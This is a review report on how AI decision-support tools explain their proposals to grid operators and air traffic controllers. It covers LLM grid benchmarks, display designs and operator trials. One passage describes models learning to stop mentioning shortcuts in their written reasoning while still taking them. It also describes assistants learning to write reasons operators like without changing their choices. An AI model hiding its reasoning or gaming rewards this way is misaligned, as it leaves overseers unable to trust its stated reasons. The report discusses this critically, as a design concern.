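The 2024 report's only test was much narrower than the design. The language model took minutes to match equipment names in the grid's operating model with those in its planning model, a job that takes staff several weeks. The laboratory has since concentrated on alarms. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. In his example, the assistant groups the alarms and shows the operator yes-or-no prompts. One offers to repeat a power-flow calculation and another to change the output of power plants. Presenting both in the same way seems unwise because only the second could do harm.

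Choi (2026) reports in *Control Room of the Future* that the laboratory had an alarm dashboard running on local computers by June 2026. American security rules keep such tools off cloud services. Choi also lists as obstacles a shortage of training data, because the data is protected by confidentiality agreements, and extreme events the AI has never encountered. Neither presentation gives figures for how operators perform with the tool.

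### Measured performance

Without tools, language models are unreliable at grid engineering. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 questions, of which they answered 39% correctly. GPT-5.4 did best with 73.5%, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The ten models did worst at spotting violations of grid limits, with 22% correct. Some questions lacked the information needed for an answer, and the models handled only 41% of these correctly. In a control room, an invented answer to such a question could be worse than no answer.

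Access to reliable data helped greatly. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the verified connections of the grids in question, its score on questions about connections rose from 70% to 97.5%. They also had it choose where to connect small generators in a local network to reduce losses and steady the voltage. GPT-5.4 could propose up to ten options, have a solver evaluate them, and use the results to choose the next ones:

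| Method | Found the best option | Average gap from the best option | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% | 147 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, one round | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% | 445 seconds |
| Simple ranking rule with solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.02 seconds |
| Step-by-step search with solver | 35% | 3.3% | 0.02 seconds |

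The solver clearly improved the model's answers, but the model was the wrong tool for this search. The largest problem had 2,278 options, and at the speed of the simple methods, a computer could try them all in about six seconds and be certain of the best. The five-round search would also be too slow for the invented case, because the total time would be 20.4 minutes (1 + 7.4 + 6 + 6), just past the moment the line overloads.

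The Greek assistant does better because its language model has an easier job. Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each with a small model on their own computers. It completed 93.7% of them and took about two seconds for a typical answer. The checks added only about 12 milliseconds. In a separate comparison, they removed either the checking software or the language model:

| | Full system | Language model without the checks | Checks with a rule-based program instead of a language model |
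|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Runs that skipped a required approval | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Answers with support for every number | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |

Without the checks, the model also invented values in all 30 runs where data was missing. The 39.2% figure exaggerates the effect of any single check, because this version also lacked the labelled facts and received raw data. When only the summaries and the final check on numbers were removed, 93.2% of answers still had full support.

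The remaining errors are more relevant to a supervisor. In 11 of 310 routine runs, the model chose the wrong data or settings, for example the solar forecast instead of the wind forecast. The numbers in those answers were all genuine, but they were for a different question than the one asked. In three other runs, the operator's request named two lines and the model proposed a study of only one. The approval step correctly held each proposal until the test program, standing in for the operator, approved it. A person might have noticed the missing line. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room trial, partly to test whether operators catch answers from the wrong source.

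Choosing which cases to study is harder than answering a set question. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find the 20 worst pairs of simultaneous line failures on a small grid. Each system could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs and received credit only for pairs it had simulated. GPT-5.5, the best language model, found 30% of the worst pairs, while a simple rule that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. Newer models may do better, but for now it makes sense to have the language model interpret the request and conventional software do the search.

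### Why fluent reasons are weak evidence

A stated reason is much harder for an operator to check than a number, which can be compared with a simulation. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) generated explanations of an AI system's behaviour using only records of the situations it encountered and the actions it took. People found these explanations as helpful as a human expert's. Such explanations are useful to someone who wants to predict what the system will do. But the method did not examine the network that made the decisions, so people's ratings can't show that it found the real reasons for those decisions.

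Language models can also make up reasons for odd results. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connected language models to conventional grid solvers and reported a 100% success rate at finding the cheapest way to run a standard test grid. Yet one of its published answers gives a total load of 4,242 MW and total generation of only 3,868 MW, which is impossible on a working grid. The assistant pointed out the gap and suggested causes such as incorrect load scaling or unreported load shedding, but tested none of them. A simpler possible cause is that the total leaves out the generator that balances the rest, since the answer counts 53 generators and the paper lists 54 for that grid. An operator would have to check the solver's results to find out.

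Jin and colleagues also asked six language models to find the most critical line failures, which took them between 25 and 93 seconds. Five named the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini named a slightly different set and reported 165%. An operator who saw only GPT-5 Mini's answer would not know that the other models disagreed. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that many failures occurred after a model had already retrieved the evidence it needed.

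A language model that proposes an action may write out its reasoning first, but that text may not explain the choice, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, meaning a way to score well without doing the task properly, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model had improved. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of leading models is becoming less informative in general.

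A grid company could cause a similar problem, without penalising anything, by training an assistant on operators' ratings of its explanations. The assistant may learn to write reasons that operators like while its choices stay the same.

### Statements the operator can open

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that trusted tools produce every number and that software check each result against the grid's limits before the operator sees it. The same principle should apply to sentences. Each statement should link to a measurement or simulation that the operator can open, and each claim about a cause should link to a test in which that cause changes. For the invented case, an assistant could support its statements like this:

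| Statement | What the operator can open | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The line will carry 460 MW | The power-flow result and the forecast behind it | Whether the forecast is right |
| Cutting plant B by 240 MW removes the overload | A second simulation with the cut | Whether plant B can deliver the cut |
| The optimiser chose plant B because it is cheaper | A rerun with B's price at 34 euros, which selects plant A | Whether the prices are right |
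| Plant B is the more dependable plant | Nothing, unless someone links its outage records | The whole claim |

The Greek assistant already does this for numbers, and RTE's connection can export a study as a program that an engineer can run again. But the Greek assistant checks only numbers, so a sentence such as "the overload comes from wind in the north" could pass without evidence. The assistant should either remove such sentences or mark them as unsupported.

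Links to simulation results don't show what the language model left out. GPT-5.5 had simulated every pair of failures it reported and still missed 70% of the worst pairs. A log lists the 80 simulations it ran, but not which of the 955 it didn't run mattered. The linked results also come from a model of the grid, which may be crude. The Greek assistant divides the country's measured load equally among 20 points, so a correctly calculated line flow could be far from the real one.

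An operator also cannot verify why a language model proposed one action instead of another. Engineers can change an input and see whether the proposal changes, but this shows only what the model responds to in the situations they test. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model on an optimiser's solutions to recommend which power lines to open, in a fixed format that software can check. The software can confirm that the grid permits the action and simulate its effects, so a supervisor can judge the proposal by those effects without having to believe the model's reasons.

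## Presenting explanations in the control room

Even accurate reasons are useless if the supervisor cannot understand them before the decision deadline, so designers have to decide what to show on the screen, in what form and when. Some of the most widely used displays leave out the controller's reasons.

### What, why and what next

The best-known scheme for the content of explanations comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, which developed it for people who work with military robots. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) divide the information into three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness (knowing a system's state, what it means and what will happen next). The last column applies the scheme to the invented case.

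| Level | Content | Message to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or proposes to do | Line will carry 460 MW in 20 minutes, 60 MW above its rating. Proposal: lower plant B by 240 MW. |
| 2 | Why, including the limits it considered | Relief costs 120 euros per megawatt from plant B and 133 from plant A. Assumes plant B can deliver all 240 MW. |
| 3 | What will follow, and how certain that is | Line at 400 MW six minutes after the order. Latest start: minute 14. If plant B delivers only 200 MW, the line will carry 410 MW. |

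Chen and colleagues suggest that a display may need only Levels 1 and 3 when time is short. In the invented case, the supervisor could do without the price comparison for 20 minutes. But the assumption about plant B should stay visible, so it is safer to repeat it in the prediction, as the last sentence of the Level 3 message does.

Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to rise with the amount of information, although software can offset part of this increase by calculating the predicted results. They do not expect transparency to raise trust in general, because operators should trust a controller less if the display reveals that it is unreliable.

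*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the scheme to information that the person gives the machine. In the invented example, the supervisor could tell the optimiser that plant B can reduce its output by only 200 MW, and the optimiser would return a new plan.

Process-control experts who reviewed the explanations in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) skipped the detailed scores and looked for the recommendation, which they wanted first and in one sentence. Raw Shapley values meant little to people who didn't know the method, so the researchers removed them. The experts also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". But rounding needs some care near a limit, because a cut of "about 200 MW" at plant B would leave the line overloaded.

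A Level 2 message can be a mark on a display instead of words. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic while the display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to its decision. One program, Hawk, marked an aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, and closing a gap of 5 nautical miles at that rate takes 25 minutes, so the controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could identify the mistake from the marked aircraft, without an explanation of Hawk's calculations.

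### Showing the safe choices

A display can show every safe action instead of explaining why the system chose one. The solution space diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology developed for air traffic control, does this for one selected aircraft at a time. It is a ring in which direction from the centre represents the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre represents its speed, with its lowest speed at the inner edge and its highest at the outer edge. Red zones mark every combination of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another, and an arrow from the centre marks the present combination. If the tip of the arrow lies in a red zone, the aircraft is heading for a conflict.

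Suppose an aircraft flies north at 450 knots and another is 50 nautical miles ahead at the same height, flying south at the same speed. They will meet in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If the first aircraft turns at once by an angle *t* and the second holds its course, the closest they come is 50 × sin(*t* ÷ 2) nautical miles. The usual minimum separation is 5 nautical miles.

| Turn, left or right | Closest distance | In the diagram |
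|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 2.2 nautical miles | Red |
| 10 degrees | 4.4 nautical miles | Red |
| 15 degrees | 6.5 nautical miles | Free |
| 20 degrees | 8.7 nautical miles | Free |

At 450 knots, the red zone reaches about 11.5 degrees to each side of the present heading. Straight ahead, it covers every speed, so the air traffic controller can see that slowing down won't help. Suppose a third aircraft adds a red zone over right turns of 10 to 35 degrees, and a program proposes a turn of 15 degrees to the left. The air traffic controller can check at a glance, without arithmetic, whether the tip of the new arrow is outside the red. The picture also shows that the margin is only about 3.5 degrees, but not why the program chose a small left turn over a large right one.

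In March 2024, the Maastricht control centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced LORD, a display based on this research. The earlier software flagged possible conflicts but left controllers to find solutions themselves, according to TU Delft (2024). Other versions of the display let controllers give the instruction by dragging the arrow, as in *Solution Space Decision Support for Reducing Controller Workload in Route Merging Task* (2021).

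Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, describe two related displays. One marks the conflict zones along the aircraft's planned track, and the other marks in red the places where a detour point would be unsafe. The second display allows only one detour point per route, which can make detours inefficient when several aircraft are in the way. They therefore built a program that searches the same kind of safe area but can use several detour points. It found a route in 3.69 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector, fast enough for an air traffic controller to try out alternatives. The program and the display would then use the same representation of safe and unsafe areas, so the program would also treat the areas shown in red as unsafe. Zou and colleagues have not yet tested whether controllers find the program's routes easier to understand.

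The same kind of picture would work for the two power plants. With the cut at plant A on one axis and the cut at plant B on the other, the forbidden zone lies below a straight boundary from 100 MW on A's axis to 240 MW on B's. The optimiser's proposal is on that boundary, with no margin. A supervisor who doubts plant B could try 60 MW at A and 120 MW at B, which is in the free area, leaves the power line at 394 MW and costs 8,400 euros an hour. But a flat picture can show only two quantities, so it cannot show a plan for switching at nine substations.

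### Evidence for several options

When the options don't fit in a picture, the display can list a few and show the evidence for and against each. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this evaluative AI and contrasts it with the usual design, in which software recommends one option and justifies it. That justification gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so it offers little help to someone who suspects another option is better. Miller proposes that the tool make no recommendation and instead give evidence for and against whichever options the person chooses to examine.

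Part of the argument rests on how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best were those who settled on a likely answer early and then looked for evidence against it. In the invented case, a display built on this principle could look like this:

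| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 100 MW | Smallest change | 8,000 euros an hour |
| Lower B by 240 MW | Cheapest, at 7,200 euros an hour | Line stays overloaded if B can fall by only 200 MW |
| Lower A by 60 MW and B by 120 MW | Line 6 MW below its rating | 8,400 euros an hour, two plants to instruct |
| Wait for a new forecast | Overload may shrink | Plants must start by minute 14 |

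The table takes longer to read than a recommendation. Miller proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes critical infrastructure as a suitable field on the same condition. In the invented case, the supervisor has that time for a single alert but not for two at once. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. Early results are encouraging. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that evidence led to more accurate decisions than recommendations did, although people wrongly rejected advice slightly more often.

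Software that makes no recommendation still influences the decision by choosing which options to show. Miller gives the example of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the right diagnosis is among the other four, the doctor gets evidence for and against three wrong ones. A grid operator would face the same problem with a shortlist of switching plans.

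### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT's GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room, and its developers regard it as a form of evaluative AI. It covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations, where there are many requests to connect solar parks. Its strategies use only changes to the connections inside substations, which cost far less than changing the output of power plants. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the tool computes strategies for a whole day, each specifying the grid's layout at every time step.

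1. A fast, simplified calculation finds the load on every line for each permitted layout and time step, both in normal operation and after each single failure. A permitted layout has at most three open couplers, the switches that join the busbars of a substation.
2. The program keeps the layouts that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It links these layouts into day-long strategies, weighing five aims: low loading in normal operation, low loading after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers and few changes between one layout and the next. It repeats the search with many different weights.
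4. It groups similar strategies and picks 20 to 30 that use different substations or do best on different aims.
5. The simulator that the control room already uses recalculates the chosen strategies in full.

In the first deployment, steps 1 to 4 run offline on past days and produce a fixed shortlist of strategies, which the developers expected to revise about once a month with the operators. Each day, the tool only recalculates how the listed strategies would perform. Running the whole search every evening would take too long, and the operators would have to study each unfamiliar strategy before daring to use it. A layout that suits one unusual day will probably not be on the list, but that seems a sensible trade-off for strategies the operators already know.

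The operator sees a table with a group of rows for each strategy and a column for each time step. The rows give the highest line loading in normal operation and after a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The operators prefer the default strategy, which keeps all couplers closed. In one published example, the default leaves lines overloaded in many hours, and switching two substations in the morning removes all but one overload. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

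Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded operators at work with the tool and broke the work into 20 steps:

| Steps | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Decides to analyse the next day, opens the tool, settles on a day and version, selects the data |
| 5–10 | Reads the default strategy, spots the congested hours, decides to look closer, opens the detailed table, finds the overloaded elements, compares their loading |
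| 11–12 | Decides that remedial action is needed, adds the tool's strategies to the overview |
| 13–18 | Reads the strategies, picks the best, then checks its details in the same way as for the default |
| 19–20 | Opens the substation drawing, reads the exact switching actions |

The operator finds the problem before looking at any solution, which gives some protection against accepting a proposal blindly. Miller cites experiments in which people similarly had to decide before they saw a recommendation. This slightly reduced overreliance, although participants liked it least. None of the 20 steps involves asking why the tool selected a strategy. Operators judge a strategy by its predicted effects, in the same tables that showed them the problem. They sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew the switching actions, which is reasonable only while the shortlist stays fixed.

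All eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, took part in the evaluation. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed all the tasks without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Three operators then worked freely on larger tasks and rated the tool's usability and the workload.

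| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Consistency of the steps between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The task score of 90 measures whether operators could navigate the software, not whether they chose good strategies. The usability score comes from three people, two of whom the researchers picked for doing best in the first round. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were much easier than a difficult shift in the control room, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress might change the results.

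Above all, no test included a poor AI solution, such as a strategy that rested on a wrong forecast or used a switch that was out of service, so the scores don't show whether the display helps operators notice one. Whether trust of 69 is too high or too low also depends on how often the tool fails. A better test would include a few flawed strategies in the shortlist, without telling the operators which, and record how many they catch and at what step.

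### One interface instead of many

GridOptions is one more application for operators who already work with dozens of screens. Operators may miss even a good explanation in one application while they are busy in another. In the usability questionnaire, the three operators gave high ratings to everything except the tool's integration, which got 3 to 4 out of 5.

The proposed remedy is called hypervision. In ordinary supervision, each application presents its own data and alarms, and the operator works out which matter and how they are connected. In hypervision, as Marot and colleagues described it in 2020, background software gathers this information into a single interface organised by task. Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left, related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects, and would later record the decision. In the invented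 case, the task would show the overload, the deadline at minute 14 and the two plants, and a colleague could add the telephone call about the boiler.

In an example from Marot and colleagues, an operator looking at forecasts at 7:00 sees possible incidents in two areas. The first may happen at about 8:30, and its only remedy has to start within a couple of minutes. The second may happen at about 9:00, and three remedies would be available after the event. Alarm messages for the two would look much the same, but tasks with deadlines would show that the operator must decide about the first area now and can wait for the 8:00 simulation to decide about the second, since that problem may have gone by then.

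Control rooms do not yet work this way. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT, Koster (2025) describes hypervision as well beyond current practice and says the existing forecasting and advice tools are isolated modules. Open-source software for a shared task interface exists, but connecting every application to it would take a lot of work.

A single interface would also make its ranking of tasks much more important. If the software gives a slow rise in voltage a low priority, the operator may have no other screen on which to notice it. Marot and colleagues want operators to be able to create and reorder tasks, partly to correct such errors. This helps when a task is ranked too low, but less when nobody has thought of the task.

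### When to show the reasons

A display can show reasons all the time, on request or only when something is unusual. Showing them all the time slows decisions if the supervisor reads them. Suppose reading the reasons adds one minute to the six the supervisor needs for each decision. With two simultaneous alerts in the invented case, the decisions then come at minutes 8 and 15, and the second misses the deadline of minute 14. If the supervisor opens the reasons for only one alert, the second decision comes at minute 14, just in time. But this works only if the supervisor opens the right one, and the supervisor has no cause to ask about a wrong proposal that looks normal.

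Showing reasons only when they are needed would solve both problems if the software could tell when that was. *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small screens, found that people preferred permanent explanations to ones that came and went inefficiently. It recommends showing them automatically when the AI may be wrong or the user is surprised. But the supervisor is there partly to catch errors that the controller can't reliably recognise itself. The display could instead use cruder signals, showing the reasons when the safety filter has changed an action, when the proposal differs from what operators did in similar situations, or when two options are nearly equal, as plants A and B are.

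Miller describes another arrangement, in which the tool gives no advice while the supervisor chooses, and presents an explanation only if its own assessment differs strongly from that choice. The drawback is that the supervisor has to solve each problem first, which is practical when planning the evening before but not when three alerts arrive at once.

Several designers want short messages in operation and full detail in training. Marot and colleagues propose a grid assistant that interrupts less often and more briefly in tense situations, with messages that are easy to dismiss. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, have built prototypes of the operational and training displays for Mallard, a program that guides simulated aircraft along fixed routes. In operation, the air traffic controller would see the planned paths, the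 points at which instructions will be due, the instructions ready to issue, and any conflicts with suggested solutions. The reasoning would appear only on request.

In training, air traffic controllers could replay each conflict step by step, including how Mallard classified it, which strategy it took from a ranked list and how the plan changed. Mallard chooses by working down that list and simulating each strategy, so the replay records how it actually made the decision. Kent and colleagues have not yet tested either display with air traffic controllers. Displays of safe choices may also suit training, and *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* explored the solution space diagram as a way for novices to learn to resolve conflicts.

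Explanations can also come after the event, when there is no deadline. Marot and colleagues note that operators get little feedback on how their actions affected the grid, and propose a detailed report on how the grid developed after each action. For the invented case, such a report could compare the predicted 400 MW with the measured flow and show whether plant B delivered its 240 MW. An operator who had read twenty of these reports would have a better basis for judging the next proposal when there is only a minute to decide.

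## How explanations change operators' decisions

Operators can like and understand an explanation and still approve a wrong action, so a trial of explanations has to measure several outcomes separately. These include acceptance, which is the share of proposals that operators approve, and understanding, which is whether operators know why the controller made a proposal and what it assumed. Trials can also measure how many wrong proposals operators catch and how long they take to decide.

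Suppose a controller makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and operators handle them with and without explanations. The numbers are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals approved | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All approvals | 83 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 87 | 92 |

With the explanations, operators approve eight more good actions, but they also approve twice as many wrong ones, an increase of three. On a power grid, the three additional wrong actions could easily do more damage than the eight additional good ones prevent. A company that measured only acceptance or the number of correct decisions would miss this overreliance and adopt the explanations. A trial can detect overreliance only if some of the proposals are wrong.

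### Advice that resembles the operator's own solution

Whether operators accept a controller's solution depends partly on conformance, which is how closely it matches the one they would have chosen. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe a test of this from an earlier project, MUFASA. Researchers recorded 16 air traffic controllers as they resolved conflicts between aircraft, then disguised each person's solutions and presented them later as the software's advice. The air traffic controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

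Westin and colleagues' MAHALO project tested conformance and transparency together in a study of 34 air traffic controllers. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. In the first session, each controller resolved six simulated conflicts six times each. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading for one aircraft whenever two were on course to meet. They could accept the heading, adjust it or choose a different solution.

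The advice came from one of three models. The personal model imitated the individual participant, and the group model imitated the participants as a whole. The optimised model used reinforcement learning to keep the aircraft apart with little detour, without using the participants' preferences. Each model's advice was shown on three displays. The first showed only a line for the new heading, the second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a text explaining the solution and stating the distance it would leave between the two aircraft. With two traffic situations, each person completed 18 runs.

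Transparency had no significant overall effect, and the trend was slightly negative. Conformance did matter, but the results from the two countries pointed in opposite directions. This table shows how far people's final solutions were, on average, from the separation that the software had aimed for in one of the two traffic situations:

| Source of the advice | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model | 1.62 nautical miles | 0.70 nautical miles |
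| Group model | 1.52 nautical miles | 1.45 nautical miles |
| Optimised model | 0.54 nautical miles | 2.02 nautical miles |

The optimised model differed between the two countries. In Italy it gave its advice 20 seconds into the run and aimed to leave 6.6 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, where the researchers had given it different options, it gave its advice more than a minute later and aimed for 10.7 nautical miles. The team had too few examples to train a personal model for each participant, so it derived each one from patterns in six repetitions. Most participants did not resolve the same conflict the same way every time, so advice from a personal model may have looked unfamiliar to the person it imitated.

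Westin and colleagues divided the participants by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised model aimed for. When the display was more transparent, participants with a similar preference responded to the model's advice as well or better. The others tended to accept it less and change it more with more transparency. In one Italian situation with the fullest display, the median participant with a similar preference kept the advised distance, while the median participant in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. This makes sense, because a text that states the planned distance makes a disagreement about it obvious.

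The evidence for this split is only suggestive. The groups had seven or nine people each, and the researchers formed them after seeing the data. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and situation allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. The team reports 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction.

Their argument about the purpose of transparency does not depend on these statistics. They point out that a good explanation should raise acceptance of a good solution and lower acceptance of a poor one. Because what counts as good depends partly on the person, they aim to help people judge whether a solution suits the situation, not to increase acceptance. But they do not describe any deliberately wrong advice in MAHALO. A participant who changed a separation of 10.7 nautical miles to 8 was following a preference,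 since both distances are well above the usual minimum of 5. The trial therefore cannot show whether the fuller displays would have helped participants notice an unsafe heading.

Westin and colleagues suggest that more personal advice may reduce the need for transparency. It would reduce disagreements between operator and software, but software that copies an operator's habits will also copy the bad ones. It will never find solutions the operator would not have thought of, though finding them is a main reason for using it. Operators also have the least reason to check proposals that look like their own. Westin and colleagues' other suggestion, which avoids most of these problems, is to let the air traffic controller set the separation that the software aims for while it continues to optimise. In the invented grid case, the equivalent would be letting the supervisor set the charge for large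 changes in plant output.

The only comparable evidence from a power grid here comes from one engineer with long experience of grid operations. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested a neural network that recommends a series of actions to clear the problems a failure would cause. Over three sessions in a simulated American control room, the engineer solved the same scenarios with and without the tool. He often disregarded its recommendations and relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge, so it made no significant difference to his speed. His heart rate suggested slightly more mental effort with the tool. The recommendations departed from normal operating practice and identified equipment by number, whereas operators use substation names. An explanation would not have fixed either problem,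 and Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that developers who want operators to trust a tool may have to improve its performance as well as its transparency.

### Reasons in training, effects in operation

TAPAS, the Spanish-led air traffic project, tested automation in two jobs with very different deadlines. One was next-day planning, in which staff decide which flights to delay so that no sector gets more traffic than it can handle. The software proposed delays and explained them with an imitation tree. In Valle and colleagues' trials, the planners found the explanations appropriate but much too detailed for daily work. They expected to use the software's step-by-step account of its solution process for training and certification. Once they understood the software's approach, they rarely went back to the explanations.

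During operations, the operators wanted to know how a solution affected each sector, such as how much delay it saved and how many flights it changed. They pointed out that they already rely on an algorithm that assigns delays automatically. None of them can see how it works, but they trust it because it solves the problem. This is a fair argument for trusting software with a task it has done well for years, but it gives little reason to trust a new controller, or to trust any software on an unusual day.

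The second job was resolving conflicts between aircraft minutes before they happened. Air traffic controllers saw which aircraft were involved, how soon and how closely they would pass, and a ranked list of proposed actions. The designers deliberately gave no separate reasons for these proposals. The controllers said more information would not have changed their understanding in the time they had. They would have preferred to see a single proposal, with others on request. They tended to accept a proposal that solved the conflict even when they disagreed with it.

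Some runs used level 3 automation, as defined in the European air traffic plan, in which the software acts and the air traffic controller monitors. In several of these runs, the researchers made the software malfunction. The controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves, as Valle and colleagues had expected of well-trained staff. The result is reassuring about the staff, but it does not show whether explanations helped, because everyone used the same display. Much of the other evidence from TAPAS is what people said in questionnaires and discussions.

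Hurter and colleagues compared their heat map of possible routes, their step-by-step storyboard and a plain picture of the proposed solution. The participants were 11 experienced air traffic controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students about to start work. They watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposal for up to a minute and drew the solution they would give. All 11 experts preferred the plain picture, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six students also chose it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Participants rated the plain picture as easier to understand than the storyboard, even though the storyboard was designed to explain.

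Experts and students differed in ways that matter for overreliance. Experts compared the software's solution with their own and expected their own to be better. Students treated the two as equals, trusted the advice more, and were more likely to say that a different proposal made them doubt their own solution. This doubt is harmful in training if it leads a student to abandon a correct solution. The heat map could also cover important information on the radar screen.

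Hurter and colleagues advise against giving explanations when operators must decide quickly, and recommend them for training, planning and reviews afterwards. TAPAS supports this advice. But the experts had little training with the new displays, each test involved only one conflict, and none of the tests measured how many wrong proposals people caught. The experts may have preferred the plain picture partly because it resembled tools they already knew. Their brain activity suggested a more positive immediate reaction to the storyboard than to the plain picture, although the difference was not significant.

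### Understanding more, and taking longer

A study of ship navigators showed more clearly how much time explanations take. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency that varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. To design the displays, the team observed and interviewed 11 navigators and then worked on the designs with five, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

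More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. But they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic slowed comprehension at every level of transparency. It also reduced situation awareness, though more transparent displays cancelled its effect on navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning.

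The task was to interpret the system, so the results concern understanding and time and do not show whether navigators would have overruled a bad manoeuvre. The researchers urge caution in time-critical uses.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which suggest that the placement of the information matters too. In the first two, automation controlled individual pieces of equipment in a simulated plant. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it affected. Extra displays gave details of particular control programs, and the second experiment added spoken messages.

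Operators using these displays responded faster to minor and major disturbances, noticed more deviations in the plant, completed more of their tasks and found the work less complex. Their reported situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as which equipment had failed.

In the third experiment, a program ran the plant's entire cold start while operators monitored it. Separate displays showed the program's current step, alerts, coming actions and history. Operators without them had to infer what the program was doing from the plant's readings. The displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or success, and operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks, probably because they were looking at the program when they should have been looking at the plant. Skraaning,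 Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, treat this experiment as a warning that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main task.

The third experiment changed both the scope of the automation and the position of the information, so it can't show which caused the harm. Position is at least a plausible cause, because the air traffic controllers in TAPAS found the conflict display much more useful after the designers moved it from a second screen onto the radar screen. An explanation of why the automation proposes lowering plant B's output is probably safest beside the overloaded line on the operator's display.

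### Catching wrong advice

None of these trials counted how many wrong proposals people caught at different levels of explanation. Counting them requires a task whose right answer the researchers know, and most studies with such tasks use simulated military vehicles and student volunteers. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 Australian students were each given 200 missions. They had 25 seconds per mission to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, after adjusting for conditions such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle and was wrong in a quarter of the missions.

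In half the missions, students saw only how much weight the software gave each criterion. In the others, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each one and a bar graph of its calculation. These are the results for the 64 students who received no information about the software's confidence:

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 85% | 91% |
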